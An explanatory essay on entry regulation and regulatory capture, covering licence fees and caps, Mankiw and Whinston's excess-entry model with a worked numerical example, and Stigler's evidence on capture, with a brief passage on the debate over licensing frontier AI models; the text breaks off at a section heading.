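# Licensing and entry restriction as remedies for excess entry, and the problem of regulatory capture

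## What entry regulation is and why economists disagree about it

Entry regulation is any rule a firm must satisfy, or any price it must pay the state, before it may operate in a market. Most businesses face some entry regulation. A café owner registers a company, waits for a kitchen inspection and perhaps buys an alcohol licence. Opening a hospital or selling a new medicine may require years of approvals.

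Economists have disagreed about these rules for most of a century. Some research shows that a market where firms must spend heavily before they sell anything can attract more firms than is good for society, in which case a fee or a limit on the number of firms could leave people better off overall. Other economists argue that such limits mostly benefit the firms already in the market or the officials who issue the permits. The two sides are often arguing about different things, partly because "licence" covers several quite different rules and partly because people defend those rules for largely unrelated reasons.

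### The forms it takes

Some entry rules set requirements for each firm without limiting the number of firms. The mildest is registration, in which a firm tells the authorities that it exists and files the papers, though the burden varies by country. In *The Regulation of Entry*, Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2002) counted the official steps that a small company had to complete in 1999 before it could open. Canada required two steps, which took two days and cost US$280. Mozambique required 19, which took at least 149 business days and cost US$256 in fees. Heavy registration rules can still reduce the number of firms, because someone who faces seven months of going from office to office may decide not to start one.

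A licence with a quality standard requires the applicant to show competence or accept rules of conduct. An electrician, for instance, may have to pass an exam before wiring houses. In 1552 the English Parliament sought to control "abuses and disorders" in alehouses by requiring them to hold a licence, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), a commentary by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of the airwaves. The commentary describes a licence as both a privilege that others lack and a set of duties. The standard affects how many electricians there are, although in principle everyone who meets it gets a licence and the regulator does not limit their number. If the training takes five years instead of two, fewer people will apply.

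Product approval requires permission for each product. Anyone may found a drug company, but the company must get each medicine past a regulator before selling it. The burden varies widely by product. The FCC sets technical standards for every device that emits a radio signal, including, according to the Brookings commentary, the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo. Medicines face a much heavier burden. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory pipeline. Firms that cannot finance that wait or find a richer partner stay out, so approval reduces the number of sellers, though here too this is a side effect.

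Other rules restrict numbers on purpose. The simplest is a licence cap, which limits how many firms may operate. New York City issues a limited number of taxi medallions, metal plates fixed to the bonnet, and a yellow cab needs one to pick up passengers who hail it on the street. A newcomer, however skilled a driver, has to buy or lease a medallion from an existing owner. A certificate of need restricts entry case by case. In many US states, a company that wants to build a hospital must first persuade a state agency that the area needs the extra beds. The agency doesn't have to announce a limit on the total number of beds, but the requirement is meant to hold that number down.

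An entry fee is a payment to the state for the right to operate, and it may or may not be intended to limit the number of firms. For example, a city might sell a food-truck permit to anyone who wants one, at a price that only covers the clerk's time. If the city instead charges $20,000 because it thinks there are too many trucks, the fee is meant to restrict entry, and the market determines which trucks remain.

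### A street with two launderettes

Suppose a neighbourhood has one launderette. To open it, the owner had to fit out the premises and buy machines. Economists call this expense the set-up cost, which is the fixed cost a firm must sink to enter, however much it later sells. Spread over the life of the machines, it comes to $140 a day. Customers bring in 100 loads a day and pay $5 a load, and each load costs the owner $2 in water, soap and power. The owner makes $300 a day above running costs, or $160 after the set-up cost.

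Now a second launderette opens across the road with identical machines. It also charges $5, and the neighbourhood has no more laundry than before, so each shop washes 50 loads a day. Each makes $150 above running costs and clears $10 after paying for its machines. Opening was worthwhile for the second owner, but it reduced total surplus, which is what goods are worth to their buyers less what they cost to produce, regardless of who gets the difference. Customers get the same 100 loads at the same price, while the second set of machines adds $140 a day in costs, so total surplus falls by $140 a day.

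The second owner had no reason to notice the loss, because the income that made the venture profitable came from sales the first owner lost. This is business stealing, the part of an entrant's sales that is taken from existing firms and so adds nothing to total output. The first owner is $150 a day worse off and the second is $10 a day better off, which together make the $140 loss.

Real entry is rarely a complete waste. A second shop would probably push the price down, and at $4 some people who used to wash their clothes in the bath would become customers. The gain from each extra load is the most the customer would have paid for it, minus the $2 it costs to wash. The lower price on the old 100 loads adds nothing to total surplus, because it only moves money from owners to customers. The second launderette therefore does more good than harm if the gain from the extra loads exceeds $140.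 Mankiw and Whinston (1986) showed more generally, in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, that free entry tends to produce too many firms when they sell the same product for more than the cost of one more unit and newcomers take sales from existing firms. Variety can have the opposite effect. If the second shop offered dry cleaning, customers might value the choice by more than the shop could collect from them, and a market can then end up with too few firms.

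In the earlier simple case, where one launderette is enough, the town could keep out a second by capping the number at one. The owner would then clear $160 a day instead of the $10 a day each owner would clear if there were two. Profit above what a firm needs to stay in the market is called rent, so the cap gives the owner an extra $150 a day in rent. Alternatively, the town could charge every launderette an entry fee of $20 a day. A second owner would stay away because the fee exceeds the $10 to be made, while the first would pay it and stay open. The fee is a transfer from the owner to the town, which can spend it on road repairs, for example. The town could raise the fee to nearly $160 before the first owner closed.

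The town could also keep the second owner away by demanding forms and inspections that take up $20 worth of staff time a day, but this is worse because nobody receives the $20. It is a compliance cost, meaning real resources that a firm spends to satisfy a rule. Actual entry rules usually combine compliance costs with payments to the government. Djankov and colleagues found that, on average, only about half of the official cost of starting a company went to the government, while the rest went on expenses such as lawyers and notaries. They left out bribes and counted the entrepreneur's own time only in a separate calculation.

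### Three reasons for keeping firms out

The launderette example concerns only the number of firms. Both owners wash clothes equally well, customers know what they are getting, and the neighbours suffer no harm. If the only problem is that firms duplicate each other's set-up costs, the state has no reason to prefer one applicant to another or to inspect either, and the natural tool is an entry fee or a cap on the number of firms.

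A separate reason to regulate entry is that buyers cannot always judge quality. A patient, for example, may not learn that a surgeon is incompetent until after the operation. The state then wants to keep out bad firms, however many good ones enter. Quality standards and product approval address this problem, as does anything else that gives buyers the information they need. Some people defend even plain registration on these grounds, arguing that it gives a company some official approval and so leads strangers to trust it.

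The third reason is harm to people who neither buy nor sell. A factory's smoke reaches people who never bought its steel, and a badly made transmitter interferes with a neighbour's radio. Informing buyers doesn't prevent this harm, because a fully informed buyer may still be content with the product. The FCC's standards for talking toys, for example, protected other users of the airwaves, not the child. Victims could instead be allowed to sue afterwards, but that works badly when the damage could exceed what the firm can pay. Requiring permission in advance makes most sense in such cases, and the permission has to concern what the firm does or makes. Limiting the number of firms helps only if the harm grows with that number, as it does when taxis congest a street.

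People often mix up these reasons. A defender of taxi medallions may complain that too many cabs are competing for the same fares, that passengers cannot tell a safe driver from a dangerous one, and that the streets are full. A cap may help with the number of cabs and the crowded streets, but it does nothing about dangerous drivers, who can buy medallions too. Conversely, a demanding safety standard will usually reduce the number of firms, and its supporters may count this as a bonus if they believe the market is overcrowded. But the standard does this by making entry more expensive in real resources, which adds to the set-up costs that made the extra firms wasteful. The standard is still worth having if it prevents enough harm, but the case for it then rests on preventing harm and gets very little support from the launderette arithmetic.

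### Two views of what governments do

The public-interest view goes back to the Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou. On this view, markets left alone often fail, through monopoly, pollution and many other problems, and a government that pursues efficiency corrects these failures. In the case of entry, officials screen newcomers so that buyers get decent goods from reputable sellers and bystanders are not harmed. If this view is right, stricter entry rules should go together with better products and less pollution, and the governments most accountable to their citizens should have the strictest rules.

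Public-choice economists assume that politicians and officials pursue their own interests like everyone else, but they differ over who gets the rent. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Economists now call this regulatory capture, meaning that regulation is steered towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from those of the public. On the tollbooth view, politicians and officials create entry rules to collect money or favours for themselves, and may leave the industry worse off too. Djankov and colleagues explain the name by comparing entry rules to road tolls. One toll, or none, may be the efficient way to pay for a road, but if every town along the route can put up its own booth, every town will, and some will block the side roads to force traffic through. On either view, public-choice economists expect strict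 entry rules to go together with weak competition and corruption, and to be found where governments are barely accountable.

The disagreement is mostly about the regulator. An economist can accept every figure in the launderette example and still oppose the cap, because the example assumes that the town knows those figures and wants the largest total surplus. Mankiw and Whinston make the same assumption explicitly. They compare the market's outcome with the choice of a planner who can set the number of firms, but not their prices, and who sets it for the good of all. Public-choice economists doubt that any real regulator behaves like this planner. They would argue that the owner, with $150 a day at stake, is the one likely to turn up at the town council's meeting.

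In the example, the cap enriches the owner but also raises total surplus. Evidence that existing firms profit from an entry rule, or that they lobbied for it, is therefore not enough to show that the public loses. We also need to know what the market would have looked like without the rule.

The dispute resurfaced over AI in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency to license the most capable AI systems. At the same hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned of regulatory capture, fearing burdens that only the big companies could carry (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). By July 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a plan for outside testing of the most powerful models before release (Constantin, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, 2026). When Anthropic's head,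 Dario Amodei, asked for more that November, David Sacks, a co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). The companies make a public-interest argument, that the harm could fall on everyone, but they are also the incumbents, and Sacks complained that they can absorb fixed costs that smaller developers cannot.

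## What an entry fee or a cap on licences can gain in economic models

Keeping out the second launderette was a clear gain because the price stayed at $5 either way. Where newcomers push the price down, a regulator who turns them away saves their set-up costs, but buyers pay more and buy less. Mankiw and Whinston worked out when the saving outweighs the loss to buyers, and the economic case for restricting entry rests largely on their answer.

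### Why the last firm in can be one too many

In their model, identical firms decide whether to pay a set-up cost, and those that pay it then compete. The assumption that the planner cannot set prices is realistic. Firms that avoid undercutting each other for fear of retaliation break no law as long as each decides alone, so a competition authority cannot simply order them to charge less.

Suppose that each firm sells less as rivals arrive, that total output rises all the same, and that the price stays above the cost of one more unit. One more firm is then worth its own profit to society, minus the value of the output it causes the others to give up:

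change in total surplus = entrant's profit − (P − c) × N × (fall in each firm's output)

Here P is the price, c is the cost of one more unit and N is the number of firms. Entrepreneurs consider only their own profit, and they keep entering until it reaches zero. The last entrant therefore adds no profit of its own, but lowers total surplus by taking sales on which other firms were earning P − c. The entrepreneur's interest matches the public's if newcomers take no sales from other firms, or if P already equals c, because then a lost sale does not reduce total surplus.

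### One market, from one firm to seven

Suppose buyers want Q million units of a product when its price is P = 8 − Q dollars. A firm pays $1 million to set up, after which each unit costs nothing to make. The firms compete as in the Cournot model, where each chooses how much to produce given what the others produce, and the price settles where buyers take the whole amount. A firm stops expanding when the price of another unit only just makes up for the lower price on the units it already sells. With N firms, each makes 8/(N + 1) million units, and the price is 8/(N + 1) dollars.

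Each firm therefore takes in 64/(N + 1)². New firms enter as long as this covers the set-up cost, so seven enter. The table gives the result for each number of firms. Consumer surplus is what buyers were willing to pay minus what they do pay, and total surplus is consumer surplus plus the firms' profits.

| Firms | Price | Total output | Consumer surplus | Profit per firm after set-up cost | Total surplus |
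|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 8.0 | 15.00 | 23.0 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 5.33 | 14.2 | 6.11 | 26.4 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 18.0 | 3.00 | 27.0 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 6.40 | 20.5 | 1.56 | 26.7 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 6.67 | 22.2 | 0.78 | 26.1 |
| 6 | 1.14 | 6.86 | 23.5 | 0.31 | 25.3 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 24.5 | 0.00 | 24.5 |

Free entry produces seven firms and a total surplus of $24.50. Total surplus is highest with three firms, at $27. Going from seven firms to three saves four set-up costs, worth $4 in total. It also reduces output by one unit, which buyers valued at between $1 and $2, for a loss of $1.50. The net gain is $2.50.

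The fourth firm is the first whose entry leaves society worse off. It sells 1.6 units, but 1.2 of those replace sales by the other three firms. The remaining 0.4 units are worth 0.72 to buyers, which is less than the set-up cost of 1. The fourth firm enters anyway because it makes a profit of 1.56 after paying that cost.

For markets of this shape, with straight-line demand and a constant cost per unit, Mankiw and Whinston found that seven firms enter where three would be best, 13 where five would be best, and 26 where eight would be best. The losses are respectively 7.8%, 5.2% and 3.8% of potential surplus, which is everything buyers would pay above running costs if the product sold at cost (32 in the worked market). As the market gets more crowded, the gap between the actual and the best number of firms widens while the loss shrinks, so the number of surplus firms is a poor guide to the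 damage.

Mankiw and Whinston concluded that a government could raise total surplus in such a market by charging a licensing fee, and that it might do harm by removing artificial restrictions already in place. In the table, for example, opening up a market restricted to three firms halves the price but reduces total surplus from 27 to 24.5.

### The fee and who pays it

The state can hold the market at three firms by charging an entry fee above 1.56 but no more than 3. A fourth firm would make a profit of 1.56 before the fee, so a higher fee keeps it out. With three firms, each makes 3 before the fee, so a fee above 3 would drive out the third as well.

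The top of that range follows a simple rule when demand is a straight line. Write A for the gap between the highest price any buyer would pay and the running cost of a unit (8 in the example), K for the set-up cost and n for the best number of firms. If we ignore the fact that firms come in whole numbers, Mankiw and Whinston's condition for the best number is (n + 1)³ = A²/K, with units chosen so that the price falls by one for each extra unit sold. Each of the n firms takes in A²/(n + 1)², which by that condition equals (n + 1) × K. After paying the set-up cost, it has n × K left. A fee that takes all of this profit, and so makes entry stop at the best number, is therefore

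fee = best number of firms × set-up cost

In the worked market, the fee that takes the whole profit is 3 × 1 = 3. The rule implies large fees. If eight firms would be best and each spends $10 million on setting up, the fee is $80 million per firm, and anything below about $63 million would let in a ninth.

Buyers pay for the improvement, because with three firms instead of seven the price doubles from 1 to 2 and consumer surplus falls from 24.5 to 18. They are 6.5 worse off unless the state returns the fee revenue to them, for example by cutting other taxes. The fee can raise at most 9, and returning all of it would leave buyers 2.5 better off. But a fee just above 1.56 raises only 4.7, so even a full rebate leaves buyers 1.8 worse off, while the three firms keep a total profit of 4.3. Buyers gain only if the fee is above about 2.17 and the state returns the revenue to them.

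If the government caps licences at three and gives them away, total surplus is the same 27, but the firms keep the entire 9. A government that cares mainly about consumers would therefore prefer free entry to this cap.

### Keeping firms out with paperwork

A compliance cost can deter the fourth firm just as well as a fee. Suppose the state requires documents, audits and waiting time that use up between 1.56 and 3 in real resources per firm. Three firms enter, as before, and the price is again 2, but total surplus is now 27 minus three times the burden. That leaves about 22.3 at the lightest burden that keeps out the fourth firm and 18 at the heaviest the third firm can bear, both below the 24.5 under free entry.

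If half of the barrier goes to the state and half is used up, roughly the split that Djankov and colleagues found, total surplus is between 22.5 and 24.7. At best, this is slightly better than leaving the market alone.

A very small compliance cost can raise total surplus in this example, because the seventh firm only just breaks even. A cost of 0.05 drives that firm out and leaves total surplus at about 25. This gain arises only because the number of firms must be a whole number. If it could vary continuously, entry would eliminate all profit, total surplus would equal consumer surplus, and any real cost that raised the price would lower both.

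A more substantial exception arises when firms differ and know their own running costs but not their rivals'. Bisceglia, Padilla and colleagues (2024), in *On Excessive Entry in Bayes-Cournot Oligopoly*, showed that a moderate entry cost then raises expected output and total surplus, and sometimes helps consumers too. Firms choose their output based on what they expect rivals' costs to be. Without an entry cost, some inefficient firms enter, and efficient firms produce less than they would if they knew that only efficient rivals had entered. An entry cost that screens out the inefficient firms leads the rest to expand. A fee of the same size would deter the same firms and also raise revenue for the state, so the finding supports a moderate entry fee more than it supports paperwork requirements.

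### What the regulator has to know

The planner in the worked market knows demand, costs and how firms compete. Real regulators have to guess these, but in this market they could be wrong by a fair amount and still improve on free entry. Three is the best number of firms for any set-up cost between 0.72 and 1.56, and a fee of 2 admits three firms across that range. A cap of two, four, five or six also beats free entry, but a cap of one does worse, leaving total surplus at 23.

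A regulator that caps the number of licences must also decide who gets them. If set-up costs differ and officials serve applicants in order of arrival, they may admit high-cost firms and shut out low-cost ones. A fee helps select the low-cost firms, since they can best afford it. An auction of three licences also helps, and the regulator doesn't need to estimate the right fee, because firms bid up to what a licence is worth to them. But the regulator still has to choose the number of licences and stop anyone from buying more than one. A single owner of all three could earn a monopoly profit of 15, while three separate winners would earn 9 in total, so the would-be monopolist can outbid them. Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter (2000), in *Implementing Efficient Market Structure*, pointed to a German sale in which ten paired mobile-phone frequencies went strictly to the highest bidders. All four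 existing operators took part, and the two largest won all ten.

Their own scheme lets the number of licences depend on the applicants' set-up costs, which only the applicants know. Each firm reports its cost, and the regulator admits firms in order from the lowest cost to the highest, stopping when the next firm's cost exceeds the surplus it would add. In the worked market, the first firm adds 24, the second 4.44, the third 1.56 and the fourth 0.72. Suppose five applicants have set-up costs of 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. The regulator admits the first three, since the third firm's cost of 1.2 is below 1.56, and stops at the fourth, whose cost of 1.5 is above 0.72. Each admitted firm earns 4 before its set-up cost and pays the state 2.5 of that, which would leave a firm with the fourth applicant's cost of 1.5 just breaking even.

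A firm gains nothing by lying about its cost. A winner's payment depends on other firms' costs, so exaggerating its own cannot reduce what it pays. If the firm with a cost of 1.5 claimed 1.1 to get in, it would displace the firm with a cost of 1.2, pay 2.8 and lose 0.3. Free entry can't match this scheme, because each firm would compare its own cost with a fixed cut-off, whereas the right number of entrants depends on all the firms' costs.

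Grimm and colleagues also found that the state never has to subsidise any of the firms it wants if every firm after the first earns at least as much before set-up costs as it adds to surplus. The market in the worked example meets this condition. However, the regulator still needs to know demand and how firms will compete, and the proof assumes that all firms have the same running costs.

Because other taxes distort the economy, a government may also reasonably put extra weight on licence revenue. The more weight it gives revenue, the fewer licences it should issue to meet its own objective. A government that cares only about revenue issues one licence and creates a monopoly. In the worked market, it could sell that licence for up to 15, compared with a total of 9 for three licences, but total surplus would be lower than under free entry.

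Other economists attach conditions to entry, so that the regulator gains some control over conduct. Kim (2001), in *Excess Entry, Entry Regulation, and Entrant's Incentive*, argued that when a firm's entry would otherwise lower total surplus, the government should not bar it but admit it on condition that it produces enough to make its entry worthwhile. Suppose demand is the same as before, the set-up cost rises to 5, and one firm is already in the market. Under ordinary quantity competition, a second firm would make a profit of 2.1 but add only 4.4 to surplus, less than its set-up cost. If its licence instead obliges it to sell 4 units rather than its preferred 2.67, the incumbent cuts its own output to 2 units. The price falls from 4 before entry to 2, and the extra output is worth 6 to buyers, so entry yields a net gain of 1 while the entrant still makes a profit.

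This gives the regulator a power that Mankiw and Whinston's planner lacks. Kim acknowledges that the condition amounts to regulating prices after entry. Someone must calculate the right output and check that the firm produces it. A government able to do that could impose the same kind of condition on the incumbent.

Yang and Zentefis (2022), in *Market Structure Design*, went further. In their scheme, firms announce prices, and a firm gets its licence only if its price is under a cap that the regulator calculates from its rivals' announcements. The regulator needn't know any firm's costs, but it must know how buyers' valuations of the products are distributed and calculate a set of payments as well as the caps. Because this may be too much to ask, they also tested a cruder rule that requires almost no information. The regulator admits only the firms with the lowest prices and doesn't intervene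 after that. The most this rule can lose, compared with the ideal, depends on how highly buyers value the product. That maximum loss is small for old flip phones and large for robotics or self-driving cars. The rule won't necessarily do badly for advanced products, but this result gives a regulator little reason to rely on it there.

### Fees in a market that is still changing

All of these comparisons concern established markets. Bennett and Estrin (2006), in *Regulatory Barriers and Entry in Developing Economies*, modelled an industry that is new to a country, so nobody knows how profitable it will be until someone tries. The first firms pay the full cost of learning the business, while later entrants learn by watching them and pay less. Free entry again brings in too many firms. A small licence fee raises welfare, but increasing the fee past a certain point lowers it. A single fee also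 generally can't produce both the right number of first entrants and the right number of firms once profitability is known.

Bennett and Estrin's result should be discounted somewhat, because they measure welfare by adding up firms' profits and leave out skilled workers, whose wage rises as firms enter. They blame the excess on firms that duplicate each other's learning costs, but with the learning cost set to zero, their formulas still produce twice as many pioneers under free entry as at the supposed optimum. Part of the gain they credit to the fee therefore comes from lower wages for skilled workers.

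Bennett and Estrin's findings on delay don't depend on that measure. Suppose a firm must pay for its licence one period before it can operate. Some entrepreneurs then buy licences they may never use, so that they can start at once if the industry turns out well. Nobody waits to see the results before applying, since the speculators would be ahead of them. If the fee is small enough, the delay can increase the number of pioneers, because potential rivals must pay up front for a licence they might not need, which limits how many will enter later. With a larger fee, delay discourages pioneers. Slow licensing is therefore an unreliable way to reduce the number of firms in a market. Bennett and Estrin suggest that speculative licences may explain why registered firms far outnumber active ones in countries with long bureaucratic delays, citing Russia.

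Set-up costs also change over time. *The Impact of Entry Regulation on Total Welfare* (2013), which fitted a model to makers of static random-access memory chips between 1974 and 2003, estimated that entry costs fell by more than 90% within three years. If the set-up cost in the worked example fell from 1 to 0.1, the best number of firms would rise from three to eight. Free entry would bring in 24 firms and yield a total surplus of 29.5, compared with 30.8 at the best number. A cap still set at three would yield 29.7, so it would lose nearly all its advantage over free entry. A fee still set at 3 would do no better, because it would also still admit three firms.

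### When the incumbent plays to the regulator

If a regulator bars newcomers under some circumstances, an incumbent monopolist can try to bring those circumstances about. Kim (1997), in *Inefficiency of the Subgame Optimal Entry Regulation*, showed that this can leave society worse off than if the government had never intervened, even though the regulator is benevolent and makes the right decision each time. The harm comes from what the incumbent does beforehand to make barring the newcomer the right decision. In Kim, *Limit Pricing through Entry Regulation*, an incumbent does better by getting the government to limit entry than by deterring rivals through its own prices.

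The manoeuvring can also benefit buyers. In Kim (2010), *Optimality of Entry Regulation under Incomplete Information*, the regulator knows that a newcomer's unit cost is 2 but not whether the incumbent's is 0 or 2. Entry is wasteful if the incumbent is efficient and worthwhile if it is not. An efficient monopolist would normally charge 5. To prove its efficiency and win protection, it cuts its price to about 3.02, low enough that an inefficient firm would lose more by copying it than it would gain from protection. The regulator learns the incumbent's cost, and buyers pay less in the meantime.

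That outcome can fail if the regulator already thinks the incumbent is probably efficient, because an inefficient incumbent can then charge the same price as an efficient one would and keep its monopoly. When a newcomer's set-up cost is 2, this becomes possible once the regulator puts the chance of an efficient incumbent at about 62% or more. Kim also notes that if the two firms' costs tend to be high or low together, the incumbent instead has an incentive to raise its price above the monopoly level, to suggest that the newcomer's costs would be high too.

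### Where the remedy fails or reverses

How firms behave after entry matters as much as how many there are. Suppose the firms in the worked market tacitly keep the price at 4, whatever their number. New firms then add nothing to output and only divide the industry's takings of 16, so sixteen firms enter and total surplus drops to 8. One firm would be best, and a cap of one would raise total surplus to 23, though the same cap would be a mistake under quantity competition.

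Now suppose that any two firms would undercut each other until the price fell to zero, which is the running cost. A second firm could never recover its set-up cost, so the first has the market to itself and total surplus is 23, although two firms would raise it to 30. The market has too few firms, which an entry fee cannot fix. Mankiw and Whinston calculate that the loss in such a case approaches 25% of potential surplus as set-up costs become small, more than three times the loss from the four excess firms in the worked market.

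This shortage arises because the number of firms must be a whole number. Mankiw and Whinston proved that, under the same general conditions that produce excess entry, free entry can fall short of the best number by at most one firm, though that firm may be the whole industry. If setting up cost 20 in the worked market, a monopolist would take in only 16 and stay away, although it would add 24 to surplus, so the state would have to pay someone to enter. Simulations by the economist Martin Perry, which they cite, suggest that this constraint matters mainly where free entry produces only one or two firms.

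Product variety weakens the case for restricting entry in a wider range of markets. The fourth firm in the worked example cost society 0.28 more than it added. If its product differed from the others, and buyers valued the extra choice at over 0.28 more than the firm could charge for it, keeping it out would be a mistake. There is no general rule for whether this effect or business stealing is stronger. Mankiw and Whinston report that entry is always insufficient under one common way of describing buyers' taste for variety and always excessive under another. In the model that economists most often use for markets with many varieties, free entry is exactly right, but Matsuyama and Ushchev, in *When Does Procompetitive Entry Imply Excessive Entry?*, point out that this result depends on a special feature of the model's demand curve, and that any departure from it can make entry either excessive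 or insufficient. A regulator would therefore have to measure how buyers value variety before knowing whether to charge newcomers or subsidise them.

Technology licensing between firms, which is separate from licensing by the state, can also reverse the conclusion. Mukherjee and Mukherjee (2008), in *Excess‐Entry Theorem*, found that when an incumbent can sell its technology to a newcomer, free entry may produce too few firms, provided the newcomer's own technology is poor enough. The incumbent's technology lowers the newcomer's costs, but the incumbent may collect much of the benefit through the price it charges, so the newcomer's profit understates the value of its entry. If the newcomer's own costs are very low, the prospect of a deal can instead attract it when it would otherwise have stayed out, which lowers total surplus. Mukherjee and Mukherjee (2003), in *Welfare effects of entry*,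 found that entry always raises welfare when the newcomer pays a royalty on each unit, while an up-front payment only makes a harmful result less likely.

According to *Excessive entry in a bilateral oligopoly*, whether entry is excessive or insufficient when suppliers are powerful depends on how they bargain with the firms they supply. Earlier work had concluded that entry is always insufficient when suppliers have enough bargaining power. Under a different bargaining model, entry is excessive even if suppliers hold all the power, as long as entering is not very expensive.

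The effect of uncertainty about production costs also depends on the model's assumptions. De Pinto and Goerke (2022), in *Cost uncertainty in an oligopoly with endogenous entry*, found that it worsens excess entry when firms compete in quantities and learn everyone's costs after entering. Khezr and Menezes, in *Entry and social efficiency under Bertrand competition and asymmetric information*, found that too many or too few firms can enter when they compete on price and keep their costs private.

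Where set-up costs are close to zero, there is usually little to gain from restricting entry. If the set-up cost in the worked market were 1/64, free entry would bring in 63 firms when 15 would be best. The loss would be only 2% of potential surplus, compared with 7.8% when the set-up cost is 1, because the wasted set-up costs are tiny and the price is already close to running cost. Mankiw and Whinston proved that the loss disappears as set-up costs approach zero, provided competition drives the price down to cost as the number of firms grows. If the firms instead keep the price at 4, they go on entering until total set-up costs equal the industry's entire takings of 16, which is half the potential surplus, no matter how little each firm pays to open.

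## Theories of regulatory capture and what capture costs

The planner in most of these models wants the number of firms that is best for society as a whole. Theories of capture start instead with the people who would decide, such as politicians who need votes and money, and the firms that stand to gain or lose. They predict which entry rules the decision-makers will adopt. We can then use the worked market to calculate what those rules cost.

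### Why firms prefer a barrier to a cheque

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries "as a rule" obtain regulation for their own benefit. He thought exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, were unusual.

His argument begins with the state's power to coerce, which no citizen shares. The state can tax firms and households and tell them what to do without their consent. An industry can try to use this power to its advantage in four ways. It can ask for cash. It can ask the state to keep out new rivals. It can seek rules that hurt substitutes or help complements, as when butter producers want margarine suppressed and airlines want subsidised airports. It can also ask the state to fix prices, because firms protected from new rivals may still undercut each other.

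Stigler noticed that powerful industries usually want government favours other than cash. His example was the American system of quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. He argued that refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. He expected an industry to prefer cash only where supply could not easily expand.

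*Extending the economic theory of regulation to the form of policy* (Rasmusen and Zupan, 1991) illustrates this preference with a numerical example. A monopolist with a unit cost of 2 earns a profit of 8, and ten identical firms are ready to enter. Entry drives the profit to zero if the state does nothing, offers a subsidy to every seller, or buys the product itself. A legal minimum price of 6 keeps the price at the monopoly level, but eleven firms share the sales and the original one earns only 0.7. With a barrier to entry, the monopolist keeps the full profit of 8.

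A barrier also appeals to the government. It needs no taxes, and buyers don't see the price go up, because the barrier only prevents it from falling. The protected profits can also pay for things that politicians want, such as air services to small towns. Rasmusen and Zupan added that in many markets, perhaps most, nobody is organised enough to demand such a policy. Where costs are too high for a second firm to survive, the incumbent doesn't need a barrier and would rather have the subsidy.

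### Why buyers seldom stop it

Stigler argued that regulation can favor firms even in a democracy where buyers greatly outnumber them, because voting is a poor way to express a small interest. Someone choosing between a train and a plane has a reason to compare them, but a voter chooses a representative every few years on hundreds of issues at once and has little reason to study any one of them.

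In the worked market, a cap of three costs buyers $6.5 million in total. If there are a million buyers, each loses $6.50, which is too little to justify spending an afternoon reading about licensing policy. Each firm with a free licence gains $3 million, which is enough to hire a lawyer.

Politicians respond to this imbalance. A representative who turns down ten large industries can expect all ten to back a rival. Stigler argued that the opponents of oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary naval shipyards, even combined, could not provide enough support for anyone to hold office. An industry offers a party the votes and resources it needs, and the resources may include campaign contributions or legal work for a politician's firm.

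Lobbying costs the industry money too, and each firm would like the others to pay. Stigler conjectured that industries with a few large firms are best at overcoming this problem. The industry also doesn't get the rules that would maximise its total profit, because small firms have political weight too. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily oil use and the largest only 3.8%.

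### Stigler's evidence

Stigler's clearest evidence came from regulators that controlled entry directly. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American interstate airlines, did not allow a single new trunk airline in the three decades after its creation in 1938. Air travel grew enormously over that period, so it is hard to believe that no new airline would have been useful. This is strong evidence that the board protected existing airlines from new competitors, but it does not show how much those airlines ultimately gained.

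Stigler also cited research finding that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60% through its power to decide which new banks to insure. This is weaker evidence of capture, because the corporation pays depositors when a bank fails and so had its own reason to be cautious about new banks.

Trucking is a more telling example. The number of federally licensed road carriers in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew immensely. A truck is cheap compared with an airline, and Stigler saw no respectable case for limiting entry because of economies of scale. The excess-entry argument doesn't justify a limit either, since a cap does little good in a trade with small set-up costs and competitive prices.

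To test whether regulation followed economic interests more generally, Stigler compared the weight limits that American states placed on lorries in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits, especially where their hauls were short and lorries competed with them most. Farmers who owned lorries wanted high limits. He therefore tried to explain each state's limit by the number of lorries on farms, the average length of a rail journey and the share of roads with a good surface.

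All three factors had the expected effect. Weight limits were about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheeled lorries and 7,900 pounds higher for six-wheeled ones in states where the average rail journey was 100 miles longer. The three factors accounted for half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled lorries, but only a quarter for six-wheeled ones. For six-wheeled lorries, the estimated effect of good roads was also too imprecise to distinguish from chance, although Stigler described all three factors as statistically significant.

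The pattern may have an explanation other than capture. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that thinly populated states would have both longer rail journeys and less reason to fear heavy lorries, which would endanger fewer people. The rules in Texas and Louisiana are harder to explain this way. Both states allowed a lorry to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. The number of stations a lorry serves doesn't change how much it damages the road.

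Stigler's test of occupational licensing was the weakest. For 11 occupations, including barbers, dentists and embalmers, he asked whether states licensed an occupation earlier if its members made up more of the workforce and if more of them worked in large cities, where they could organise more easily. Nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, and all nine had the sign he expected. Many of the others did not, and he admitted that the results were "not robust". When he pooled the occupations, only the share of members in large cities mattered. Carrigan and Coglianese note that a government acting for the public might also license earliest in cities, if buyers there had more to gain from a guarantee of quality.

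### A regulator who needs voters too

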